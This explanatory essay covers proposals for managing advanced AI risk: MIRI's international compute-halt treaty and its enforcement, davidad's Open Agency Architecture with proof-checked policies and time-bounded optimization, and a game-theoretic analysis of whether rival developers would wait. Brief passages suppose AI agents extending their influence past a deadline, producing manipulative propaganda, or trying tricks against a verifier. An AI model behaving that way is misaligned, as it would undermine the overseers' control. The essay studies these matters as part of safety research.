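The ban starts slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Governments would also have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose this size to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s at half their theoretical speed reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run on an unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

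Intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 chips or more, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. Governments would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections requested by other members to find those. Inspectors would have to visit in person at first, because chips that can securely report how they are used are probably two to five years away. If a country goes ahead anyway, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to air strikes on AI hardware.

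MIRI therefore still wants someone to be able to shut down dangerous projects by force, but it now proposes that governments do this under published rules. That position is much closer to what Critch said he could support.

### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments would need time to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project is in place to build it cautiously.

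Regulators might find it very hard to tell when those conditions hold. In 2024, MIRI mentioned an alternative proposed by Soares, in which researchers would stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead enhance human intelligence or emulate human brains in software. MIRI considers this far less risky, and it's easier to tell whether it has worked. Soares and Yudkowsky both think people at today's level of ability should leave alignment to smarter humans. Arbital had already listed human enhancement as a pivotal act that a limited AGI might help bring about. Under a halt, people would have to do it without the AGI.

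MIRI gives no date for this either. Any method that works on embryos would take at least twenty years to produce adult researchers, who would then have to solve alignment.

The first phase of *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The later phases set up lasting international institutions and then develop a science of intelligence, so that people can build powerful AI that stays under their control. ControlAI's long-term solution is therefore better engineering, rather than the smarter people Soares and Yudkowsky rely on.

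Some critics think the MIRI treaty has no good way to end the halt. In the LessWrong comments on *New report*, the post that announced the treaty, one critic argued that developers should be allowed to continue once they have a credible case that they can control their systems. The treaty would instead substantially slow safety work on current kinds of models, which delays R as well as F. Scher and colleagues answer that relying on AI to do the alignment research would be an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones are more dangerous to build.

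They also reject pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Carlsmith disagrees, and would save what limited restraint is possible for when AI is most useful for safety. Neither side has changed its mind, but the disagreement has narrowed since 2025 because the treaty lets people keep running existing models, and a halt agreed today would leave safety researchers with much more useful models than a halt in 2025 would have.

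### Whether a halt can last for decades

If the safe way forward takes decades, then H, the delay people achieve, has to last decades too, and only a global halt could last that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

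Cheaper training is a threat even to a global halt. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, half the sixfold rate used in the previous section. At that pace, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks from 16 chips to one in:

ln(16) / ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

At sixfold a year, it takes about a year and a half. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if feasible.

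MIRI proposes a treaty that would ban research that makes AI training cheaper. It would restrict work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but still allow applied work such as medical diagnosis. MIRI thinks governments can enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

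The ban would have to work extremely well. Suppose the limit can fall from 16 chips to one over 20 years, the length of ControlAI's first phase, but no further. The efficiency of training can then grow each year by a factor of at most:

16^(1/20) ≈ 1.15

So the ban has to cut progress from threefold a year to about 15% a year, and keep it there for two decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shrink the safe limit from 16 chips to about two, possibly with little warning. They also accept that the treaty would fail if someone got a different approach to AI to work with far less computing power.

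This calculation may be too pessimistic. As the previous section noted, Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped large training runs most, so small clusters may gain less than the headline rate. A ban would also end most of the funding and large experiments that produce new methods.

AI that can do research is probably a bigger problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to start before anyone had built AI that could automate AI research, and in August 2025 they didn't think running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. METR now estimates that AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic. A secret project may therefore need fewer of the rare experts inspectors would watch, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Inspectors would have to check how people use existing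 models as well as whether they are training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible.

The delay has also weakened the training limit. If efficiency has improved between threefold and sixfold a year, 10^24 operations can now train a model that would have taken roughly 4 to 11 × 10^24 in August 2025. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so the limit would no longer block the kind of model it was designed to block. The coalition could lower it, but would then have to look for smaller clusters too.

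Countries can also leave the treaty. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Because the treaty lets members keep their chips, a country that broke the rules might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay this by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues weren't convinced that the extra time justified destroying them.

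No government has adopted the treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) was still arguing for it in May. Scher and colleagues don't promise that the treaty would last as long as necessary. They say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

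## The Open Agency Architecture and its 2023 timetable

The safest design Arbital described was an AI that only proves theorems, but nobody could name a theorem whose proof would save the world. In December 2022 David Dalrymple ("davidad") proposed a way to write one. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he suggested that people describe the world in mathematics, then ask a powerful AI for a plan and a proof that the plan causes no catastrophe in the world as described. He wanted a system that could end the acute risk period without creating worse risks than people already face. It is called an "open agency" because many people and AI services would run it together, more like an organisation than a single agent.

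### From world model to deployment

The design separates describing the world, planning and acting. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie explain it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, as a sequence of four steps:

1. **Describe the problem.** Language models close to human level draft a world model from the scientific literature, and people check it line by line. Other AI assistants help people write down, in the same formal language, what must not happen. They also look for futures that satisfy every written rule but that people would still hate.
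2. **Find a plan.** Developers train a policy, meaning a program that chooses actions, inside the world model. A checker then tries to prove a limit on how likely the policy is to break each rule. Governments and other groups want different things, so developers train several policies and a bargaining procedure picks one.
3. **Examine it.** People attack the chosen policy with ordinary safety tests and vote on whether to use it.
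4. **Run it for a fixed period.** The policy trains and supervises narrow AI agents that do the detailed work, each with a much shorter time limit. If people dislike the results, they delete the policy and start again.

In this scheme, people have to understand the world model but not the policy. Dalrymple thinks this division is realistic because a simple world can have an optimal plan far beyond human understanding, as in Go. The checker works on the whole policy, including the parts no person could follow. Highly capable AI can speed up the search for a proof, but it can't get a false proof past a correct checker.

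Dalrymple also wants to limit what the policy knows. In comments on the Alignment Forum, he says developers would throw away the AI assistants that helped with the world model and train a completely new policy that would learn about the world only through simulations.

### Credal sets

No single world model will be exactly right, and experts will disagree about which is closest. Dalrymple deals with this by using credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, without requiring anyone to say how likely each distribution is to be the true one. The policy has to stay within its safety limit under every distribution in the set, including the one where it performs worst.

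Suppose two hydrologists disagree about how often a river floods, and an AI has to manage the dam. The safety limit is a 1% chance that the dam overflows while the AI is in charge. The 1% figure is invented.

| Policy | Overflow risk, dry model | Overflow risk, wet model | Average with 90% weight on the dry model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 0.1% | 4% | 0.49% | 4% |
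| Keep it part-empty | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.125% | 0.8% |

An engineer who averages the two models would allow a full reservoir if 90% sure of the dry model, but forbid it if less than about 77% sure. The decision therefore depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the engineer uses a credal set instead of averaging, the wet model alone is enough to rule out the full reservoir, and a partly empty one is allowed.

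The set also includes every mixture of the two models. If w is the weight on the dry model, the overflow risk with a full reservoir is:

0.1w + 4(1 − w) percent

This is highest when w is 0, which gives the wet model alone. A mixture is never worse than the worse of the two models, so the checker only needs to test those two.

Keeping the reservoir part-empty as a precaution reduces the electricity it produces, and a wider set of models means giving up more. If a third hydrologist's model gives a 2% chance that lowering the water sets off a landslide and makes the dam overflow, neither policy passes, and the AI never gets to run the dam. Dalrymple considers this kind of paralysis the most likely way for his approach to fail.

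### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple named four hypotheses that all have to be true for the project to succeed. He expected that if one was false, people would find out before deployment, which would make it "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He didn't list tests for them, but it's fairly clear what would count against each.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world model accurate enough for ending the acute risk period, and can understand it as well as they understand existing science. The hypothesis would be in doubt if scientists kept observing safety-relevant events that nothing in the set of models allowed for. It would also fail if they had to make the set so wide that no useful policy could pass.

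Deontic sufficiency is the hypothesis that a list of prohibitions can keep people safe without a full account of human values. In Dalrymple's example, you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He hopes to define most prohibitions as bans on violating boundaries, such as the one between a person and the outside world. The AI could then protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably couldn't treat cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. The hypothesis would fail if testers kept finding disasters that broke none of the rules, or if the rules needed to exclude those disasters also excluded everything useful.

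Propaganda is a hard case for formal safety rules. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), another of Dalrymple's posts, asked how a rule could forbid AI-written arguments that drive people effectively insane, since it seems to need a definition of a good argument. Dalrymple wants to penalise the AI for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, and would leave the world model deliberately vague about how people behave. If the AI can't predict how people will react to interference, the surest way to keep the worst-case change small is to leave them alone.

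The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that anything useful an AI does will have side effects on people, and asked how the system would allow these while forbidding propaganda. Nobody in the discussion gave a full answer. Dalrymple accepted that someone could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

The model-checking hypothesis is that computers will be able to prove useful limits on what a trained policy will do, soon enough for a coalition to adopt the method. Kolly and Ségerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But for AI agents that act in an environment, the methods worked only in simple settings.

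One critic thought the approach couldn't work even in principle, because the real world has too many possible states to check and grouping them loses precision. Dalrymple replied that a proof about grouped states can still be valid, though the bound it proves may be too loose. For example, a proof that the risk is below 30% would be correct but useless if the agreed limit were 1%. He didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and was counting on AI to find better proofs. The hypothesis fails if the provable bounds stay too loose for every policy strong enough to matter.

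Dalrymple was most confident about time-bounded optimization, the hypothesis that developers can train an AI to do well over a fixed period without locking in anything permanent. The reward would turn negative if the AI kept going past its deadline. This gives people a shutdown timer, which Dalrymple prefers to a shutdown button because building an AI that accepts correction at any moment is much harder. Agents that used their allotted time to extend their influence beyond it would be evidence against the hypothesis. Joe Collman, another commenter, asked whether limiting the AI's goals to a fixed period also removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

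The length of the period varies widely across descriptions. The original proposal allowed the main policy "some number of decades", Kolly and Ségerie gave a week as an example, and a comment by Dalrymple gave days. A short period makes the list of prohibitions easier to write. Dalrymple was optimistic about rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, while Kolly and Ségerie thought relying on a partial list for decades could be risky. But with one-week deployments, people would have to approve a new one every week until the danger was over.

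### Modelling the whole world

Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of the most significant science projects in history, but he still thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that cost several billion dollars. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a review by someone who had discussed the plan with him, called it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider.

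Kolly and Ségerie argue that the model can leave out the deepest physics and only has to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it, because a policy cautious enough to pass the checker wouldn't interfere with risky physics experiments. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". Simulating a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a room of 50 cubic metres contains 5 × 10^28 such cubes. Researchers also still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

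The proposed model would have several levels of detail and use the finer ones only where they matter. It would need the laws of chemistry for a robot doing a chemistry experiment, but mostly not for a robot crossing an empty room. Another commenter described the model as a very coarse projection of the world. This answers the objection about computing power, but it requires the modellers to know in advance where detail matters. A superhuman planner might find a process that depends on some small physical effect they left out.

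Computers raise a similar difficulty. One commenter asked how the world model would handle a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders don't know about. If the only solution is to prove every program and chip free of flaws, the project could easily cost more than the collider. Someone else replied that the checker could reject any action that *might* exploit a flaw, and developers could penalise such actions during training. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify.

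The objector agreed that it's easier to prove one action safe than to prove a whole computer system has no flaws, but doubted that formal methods could soon prove even single actions safe for an AI doing useful work. The defender accepted that nobody knew how much such an AI could accomplish. The same problem comes up throughout the debate. A modeller can cover almost any gap in knowledge by widening the credal set, but fewer useful policies pass each time.

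A commenter on the original proposal thought it depended mostly on choosing the right set of models. The set has to be wide enough that any trick a hostile AI might try is exposed by at least one model, and narrow enough that some sensible plan still passes. The commenter argued that if this is possible at all, it should be possible in a tiny example. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and said that such a demonstration was on his list.

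The reviewer suggested a robot factory as a more practical test, since an AI that can help end the acute risk period should at least be able to run one. The reviewer doubted that anyone could prove such a factory safe by this method. Dalrymple has mentioned the easier job of installing solar panels with robots that don't harm animals or damage buildings, and that talk to people only from a strict script. He thinks people can probably specify this without causing paralysis, but it wouldn't end the acute risk period.

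The time needed to build the model depends mostly on how much of the work AI can do. One commenter guessed closer to 60 years than six. Kolly and Ségerie were more hopeful. They reasoned that AI that can quickly program something like Microsoft Flight Simulator might also be able to extract the necessary science from about two million papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. Dalrymple expected this stage to involve mostly organising science that people already understand rather than making discoveries.

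That seems plausible for the drafting, but people would still have to check the result, and few could understand it well enough to do so. Kolly and Ségerie wanted to use infra-Bayesianism, a theory that builds on credal sets. They report that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop it, said only three people fully understood her main series of posts on the theory. A large international project would need thousands of experts who could read the model, or at least tools that hid most of the mathematics. Kolly and Ségerie mention AlgebraicJulia, a software project, as a sign that such tools are possible.

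### Why a stopgap

Dalrymple would rather have AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he didn't think anyone would know how to build them before somebody built AGI. He therefore wanted a defensive system that needed less insight into ethics and could protect people in the meantime. He called this a compromise and accepted that humanity would eventually need AI with a much fuller understanding of human values. MIRI wanted a minimal AGI for a similar reason, but Dalrymple proposed to establish trust by checking a proof about the system's behaviour instead of understanding its inner workings.

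The stopgap still requires dangerous AI capabilities. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple uses roughly human-level AI to write the world model and allows superintelligence, kept inside a secure computer, to search for plans. Kolly and Ségerie thought the world model would require an AI more capable than one that can publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement. If they were right, F comes before R, and the plan can't succeed unless people hold back frontier development.

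Dalrymple's answer was limits on training compute that apply effectively everywhere, with monitoring to enforce them. Kolly and Ségerie estimated that the major labs would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. They warned that the plan could fail quickly if AGI came early or if even some of the major labs refused. But they thought a failed attempt at it wouldn't destroy the world through an AI race, which they saw as an advantage over OpenAI's plan at the time to have AI solve alignment.

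A coalition might be easier to form around this plan than around a simple halt, because members would get a say in what the system does. Dalrymple also thought companies with different strengths could each build different parts, as countries did with the International Space Station. But members would first have to agree on who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each gets.

In a forum comment, Dalrymple gave the architecture about a 30% chance of working in time and said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

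### The roadmap and what happened

Kolly and Ségerie assumed in their April 2023 roadmap that everything would happen as fast as possible. Ségerie checked the roadmap in a review he wrote around the end of 2024.

| Stage | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early research and small experiments | July to September 2023 | Mostly missing at Ségerie's review |
| First projects inside AI companies | October to December 2023 | Dalrymple skipped this stage |
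| Joint commitment by the labs to invest more | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Government funding arrived, without a commitment from the labs |
| International consortium to build the system | 2029 | Not yet due |

Ségerie looked at four projects from the first stage. A large team of mathematicians was still working on the formal language for the world model. Nobody had trained a language model to guide the checker's search or built a toy version of the architecture. Language models had more or less learned to write formal models in PRISM, a language that existing checkers can read, but Ségerie thought this would have happened anyway.

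Ségerie worried most about the lack of any prototype, which was his main reason for not recommending this kind of research to policymakers. The roadmap had called for an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a small demonstration in a video game, followed by a version for electricity grids. He argued that if the demonstration was easy, somebody should have built it by then, and that if it was hard, people needed to know. The reviewer who doubted the cost estimate similarly complained that most of the technical effort had gone into mathematical foundations when small prototypes could have tested the main disagreements. The reviewer expected those prototypes to fail and wanted to find out early.

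It isn't clear what the toy was supposed to be. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what the phrase could mean, and said that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another commenter took it to mean running the whole procedure, with a model, a specification and a checker, inside a video game. Someone later noted in the same discussion that ARIA had put out a funding call for prototypes of this kind, with Atari games as an example.

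Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023), a group that included Dalrymple and Ségerie, planned a simplified version of the architecture to help institutions make decisions, such as how to divide a budget. Its simplest "world model" would be a council of experts who write down the outcomes they expect from each option. The group had some code for bargaining between two parties. They also had promising early results, though only in low dimensions, on dividing a continuous world into a manageable number of states. They thought labs might reject the approach as too costly unless someone first showed it worked. Ségerie knew of no public result from this effort.

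Dalrymple did far better at raising money and finding allies. He became a programme director at ARIA, where his successor programme, Safeguarded AI, received $74 million over four years, and he published a joint manifesto with well-known researchers. Ségerie therefore considered the third stage "almost here". This seems generous, because the roadmap described that stage as a formal arrangement among the labs and called it the critical one. The funding was less than a fiftieth of the collider's cost, so it could pay for research on the plan but not for the world model.

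Ségerie still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period in a somewhat democratic way. But he concluded that it probably wouldn't happen in time, and that international coordination was an even bigger obstacle than he had believed. Politicians weren't seriously considering a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory like the one for particle physics. If formal verification proved too hard, he suggested, part of the plan might still work as ordinary software engineering, with AI writing readable code that people can test.

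In March 2024, Dalrymple noted that Safeguarded AI had made the original proposal largely outdated. ARIA then redirected Safeguarded AI in 2025 because frontier models had improved faster than expected.

Even on schedule, the roadmap would probably have been too slow. The planned consortium would only start building the system in 2029, and the roadmap has no completion date. If work started in January 2029 and took two years, an invented and optimistic figure, the system would be ready in January 2031. If someone could build a dangerous system by July 2028, the middle of the range current forecasts suggest, and the capability took seven months to spread, everyone would have to hold back for almost two years. That assumes the first builder is cautious and the safe system takes effect the day it is finished. If nobody could restrain the first builder, the delay would have to be two and a half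 years.

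## The Safeguarded AI programme's argument that rivals would wait

The Open Agency Architecture needed every major developer to hold back while a consortium built it. Dalrymple's next programme, Safeguarded AI, included an argument for why they might agree. If safe methods could end the acute risk period in under 15 years, and could produce more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime, then rivals who understood the danger could agree to wait. He supports this with a short game-theoretic argument about H, the delay people can secure, in an appendix to the programme's first thesis.

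ARIA launched the programme in 2024 with £59 million over four years. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) compares the assurances ARIA wanted with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One suggested use was balancing Britain's electricity grid, a task that cost £7 billion in 2022/3. Dalrymple hoped to have a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

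### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper lets an AI act only if a checked proof shows that its risk is below an agreed bound. In the workflow Dalrymple describes, developers start with several copies of a pre-trained frontier model:

1. Some copies, limited to roughly human ability, help scientists turn papers and data into a mathematical model of the job. Others help expert users write the safety specification. People audit every change.
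2. Developers train another copy, which may be far more capable than any human, to do the job in a way that is easy to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that this controller keeps the chance of harm below the limit under every starting condition the model allows. A simple checking program, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. Operators switch the controller on only if the proof passes.

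A specification might require that the controller have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. With this comparison, a grid controller doesn't fail the specification because of a storm that would have cut the power anyway. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple adds a backup controller, which performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations. It takes over whenever verification of the main one fails.

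This is more modest than the earlier architecture, because each gatekeeper needs a model of one job instead of the whole world. But a safe grid controller doesn't stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Dalrymple wanted the demonstrations to change rivals' beliefs. He expected sceptics to claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system couldn't compete, and that nobody would use one even if it could compete. If the programme refuted those claims, experts might agree that the drawbacks of waiting were acceptable.

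### The game

In Dalrymple's model, two players each choose once whether to wait or race. A player who waits (Dalrymple's "safe design" choice) commits to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. That player can still use very powerful AI and make some money from it. A player who races (the "mainstream" choice) builds AI without making that commitment.

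Dalrymple measures every outcome on a scale where 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned, and 0 is an accident, whoever causes it. He then assumes:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and safe AI with probability 0.6%.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to finish first. A player who waits while the other races has a 5% chance of finishing first.
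- A player who loses to aligned mainstream AI keeps 10% of the value. A player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99% of what the winner gets, because the safe system is supposed to serve everyone.
- Players discount the future at 5.33% a year, which was the US federal funds rate when he wrote the thesis.

Dalrymple chose the 50% figure as the "minimally confident" value for someone who doesn't want to claim to know either way, rather than estimating it from evidence.

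The cost of waiting depends on T, the number of years it lasts, and on α₀, the share of mainstream AI's value that players can still earn in the meantime. After T years the restriction ends and they get full value. With γ = 1/1.0533 as the yearly discount factor, the share of total value they retain is:

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Dalrymple's main example has a ten-year wait and an interim value of 16.9%. Since γ^10 is about 0.595:

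α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

The loser's 99% share of this is about 0.657 before rounding, against 0.663 for the winner. Each payoff is then an average over who finishes first and whether there is an accident:

- Both wait: 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657)/2 ≈ 0.66
- You race while the rival waits: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- Both race: 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 ≈ 0.28
- You wait while the rival races: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

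| Your payoff | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

You do better by waiting if the rival waits (0.66 versus 0.51) and by racing if the rival races (0.28 versus 0.08). So waiting together and racing together are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Racing is harder to avoid in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by racing whatever the other does.

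Both players prefer waiting together to racing together by a wide margin, but a player who waits alone ends up with almost nothing. Waiting gains a player about 0.15 over racing if the rival also waits, and loses about 0.19 if the rival races, so waiting is the better bet only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to wait.

How confident each side must be that its rival will wait depends partly on how badly the loser of a race does. If the loser kept half the value instead of a tenth, 41% confidence would be enough. A believable promise to share the gains would therefore make it easier to start waiting, though it wouldn't reduce the temptation to race ahead of a rival that is already waiting.

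### How long they would wait

The thesis gives results for a few combinations of numbers. Rerunning its formulas with others shows where the argument stops working. With the accident risks unchanged, waiting together is stable only if players retain more than about 0.505 of the value. That sets a limit on the length of the wait:

| Interim value of safe AI | Longest stable wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1 years |
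| 5% | 14.2 years |
| 12% | 15.9 years |
| 16.9% | 17.4 years |

Dalrymple's headline limits of 15 years and 5%, taken together, fall slightly short of what would make rivals wait. A wait of exactly 15 years would need an interim value of about 8.6%, rather than 5%. The shortfall matters little because the inputs are rough and he described the limits as bounds to beat.

More surprisingly, raising interim income from zero to 16.9% adds only about four years, because most of the retained value comes after the wait is over. A large part of the programme aimed to show that safe AI could be profitable, but in this game, finishing two or three years sooner would achieve about as much. Interim profits might still matter for reasons outside the game, such as keeping investors and voters patient.

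Dalrymple has since given a rough idea of the interim value. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough for a boxed superintelligence to do safely. This is a share of today's economy, not of what unconstrained AI would earn, and it could be much too high if unconstrained AI made the economy far larger. Taken at face value, the estimate allows a wait of 14 to 16 years.

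Impatience has a larger effect on how long a rival would wait. An investor who discounts at 10% a year would wait less than eight years if the interim value were 5%. A government worried about the next election could be even more impatient.

The thesis also charts people's beliefs about the two quantities. Dalrymple estimated that people at the time believed in 30 years and 3%, values at which both players would rather race together than wait together. After a successful programme, he hoped people would believe in 13 years and 6%, with the real values at 10 years and 16.9%. But players act on what they believe, and at 13 years and 6% the agreement is fragile. Waiting together is worth 0.53 and cheating on a rival who waits is worth 0.50, so each player would need to be about 87% sure the other would wait. Even a programme that met its own goals could therefore have left rivals too suspicious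 of each other to wait.

The timing has also become less favourable. Ten years from the programme's launch is 2034, but most current forecasts put AI that can automate research between 2027 and 2029, so rivals would have to hold back for five to seven years.

### How dangerous they have to think racing is

Whether waiting together is stable depends far more on the players' belief about accidents than on the interim value. With a ten-year wait and an interim value of 16.9%, waiting together stops being stable if players put the accident risk of mainstream AI below about 34%. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would still prefer waiting together to racing together, but each would cheat by racing.

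| Perceived accident risk of racing | Longest stable wait, at 16.9% interim value | Confidence in the rival needed for a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 months | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 2.2 years | No confidence is enough |
| 25% | 6.6 years | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 12.4 years | 82% |
| 50% | 17.4 years | 57% |
| 70% | 35 years | 23% |

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a similar game. In that game, a pause is stable once the perceived risk of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how much better winning is than nobody building superintelligence, and D is how much worse doom is. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it's 99 times as bad.

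The two games' results are closer than they seem. In Dalrymple's numbers, winning is 0.34 better than waiting together and an accident is 0.66 worse, so an accident is only about twice as bad as winning is good. With those values, the post's formula gives 0.34/(0.34 + 0.66), the same 34% threshold. The main difference is in how a decision-maker weighs extinction against delay. Dalrymple's scale is basically an investor's, and treats the end of humanity as the loss of all future profit. The threshold is lower for somebody more patient. When he ran the game with a discount rate of 1%, a ten-year wait was stable once the perceived risk exceeded roughly 9%.

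Most people would probably say that extinction is much more than twice as bad as winning is good, which supports the post's argument. But the people who decide may have personal reasons to hurry. One commenter pointed out that a leader who gets superintelligence quickly could live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's writer replied that most government decision-makers don't think about life extension yet, though lab CEOs might.

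The post also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. A 10% risk meets the threshold for waiting if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but it is far below Dalrymple's 34%.

Players may also disagree about the risk, a possibility Dalrymple's single figure leaves out. An agreement to wait can then last only as long as the least worried player thinks it should. Suppose one side puts the risk at 60% and the other at 10%. The less worried side races regardless. The more worried side expects this, and because it now gets 0.22 from racing and only 0.07 from waiting, it races too.

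Dalrymple has become one of the less worried. He now puts his probability of doom below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022. Only about a fifth of that is the chance that he's wrong about AI systems tending towards wisdom, and the rest includes catastrophic misuse and wars between AI-equipped powers. At 5%, his own game supports a wait of less than a year.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he gave almost exactly this explanation for why he no longer expects a slowdown. He said ordinary alignment methods are working well enough that each side now fears its own AI less than it fears secret cheating by the other. He thought coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more. But under his payoffs, racing together remains stable until the perceived risk passes about 93%. Shared fear makes an agreement possible, but the players still have to trust each other enough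 to begin.

### Whether each side can see what the other does

Rivals who can inspect each other need less fear of an accident to keep waiting. In the basic game, a player who cheats keeps the whole advantage of surprise. If the rival might instead notice early enough to resume racing on equal terms, a cheater who is caught gets only the payoff from racing together. At a perceived accident risk of 10%, a ten-year wait would collapse without inspection, but it is stable if each side has at least a 59% chance of catching the other in time. Even if both sides thought mainstream AI was perfectly safe, a 75% chance would be enough, because neither wants to risk losing a race that leaves the loser with a tenth.

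This makes verification the most promising part of the argument to work on. The programme was meant to contribute to it, since Dalrymple planned an open platform where countries could check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that they follow agreed rules. However, a certificate can show only that a particular system is safe, not that its owner has no other system.

Dalrymple has become pessimistic about that harder question. He says a data centre can be hidden under a mountain, and that AI development gives off no signal like the seismic waves and radioactive traces of a nuclear test. Scher and colleagues were more hopeful about finding large sites. But catching a cheater in time is harder than finding a site, because a few months' warning may not be enough to catch up if AI is improving itself quickly.

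He also blames China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which Reuters reported in late 2025. He thinks Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect the effort to succeed, whether or not it does, and that this makes a general slowdown unattractive to them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* likewise concludes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely.

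Visibility among American companies has improved. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. If this works as described, either company would find it much harder to race in secret, though the arrangement does not address secret projects in other countries.

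### A leader close to finishing

Dalrymple gives each player an even chance of winning if both race. Suppose instead that one player, the leader, would win nine times out of ten. With a ten-year wait and everything else unchanged, a race is worth 0.46 to the leader instead of 0.28, and the leader has to be 72% sure that the rival will wait before waiting is worthwhile. The follower has to be only about 9% sure that the leader will wait. If the leader puts the accident risk below about 28%, it would rather both raced than both waited, so even perfect inspection wouldn't persuade it to wait.

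This is a serious weakness in a ten-year plan, because somebody may get close to AGI during the wait. Players in Dalrymple's game also choose only once, while real developers can reconsider every month. *The Suicide Region* instead models the race to AGI as a preemption game in continuous time, where either side can move at any moment and gains by moving first. Tan uses this model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

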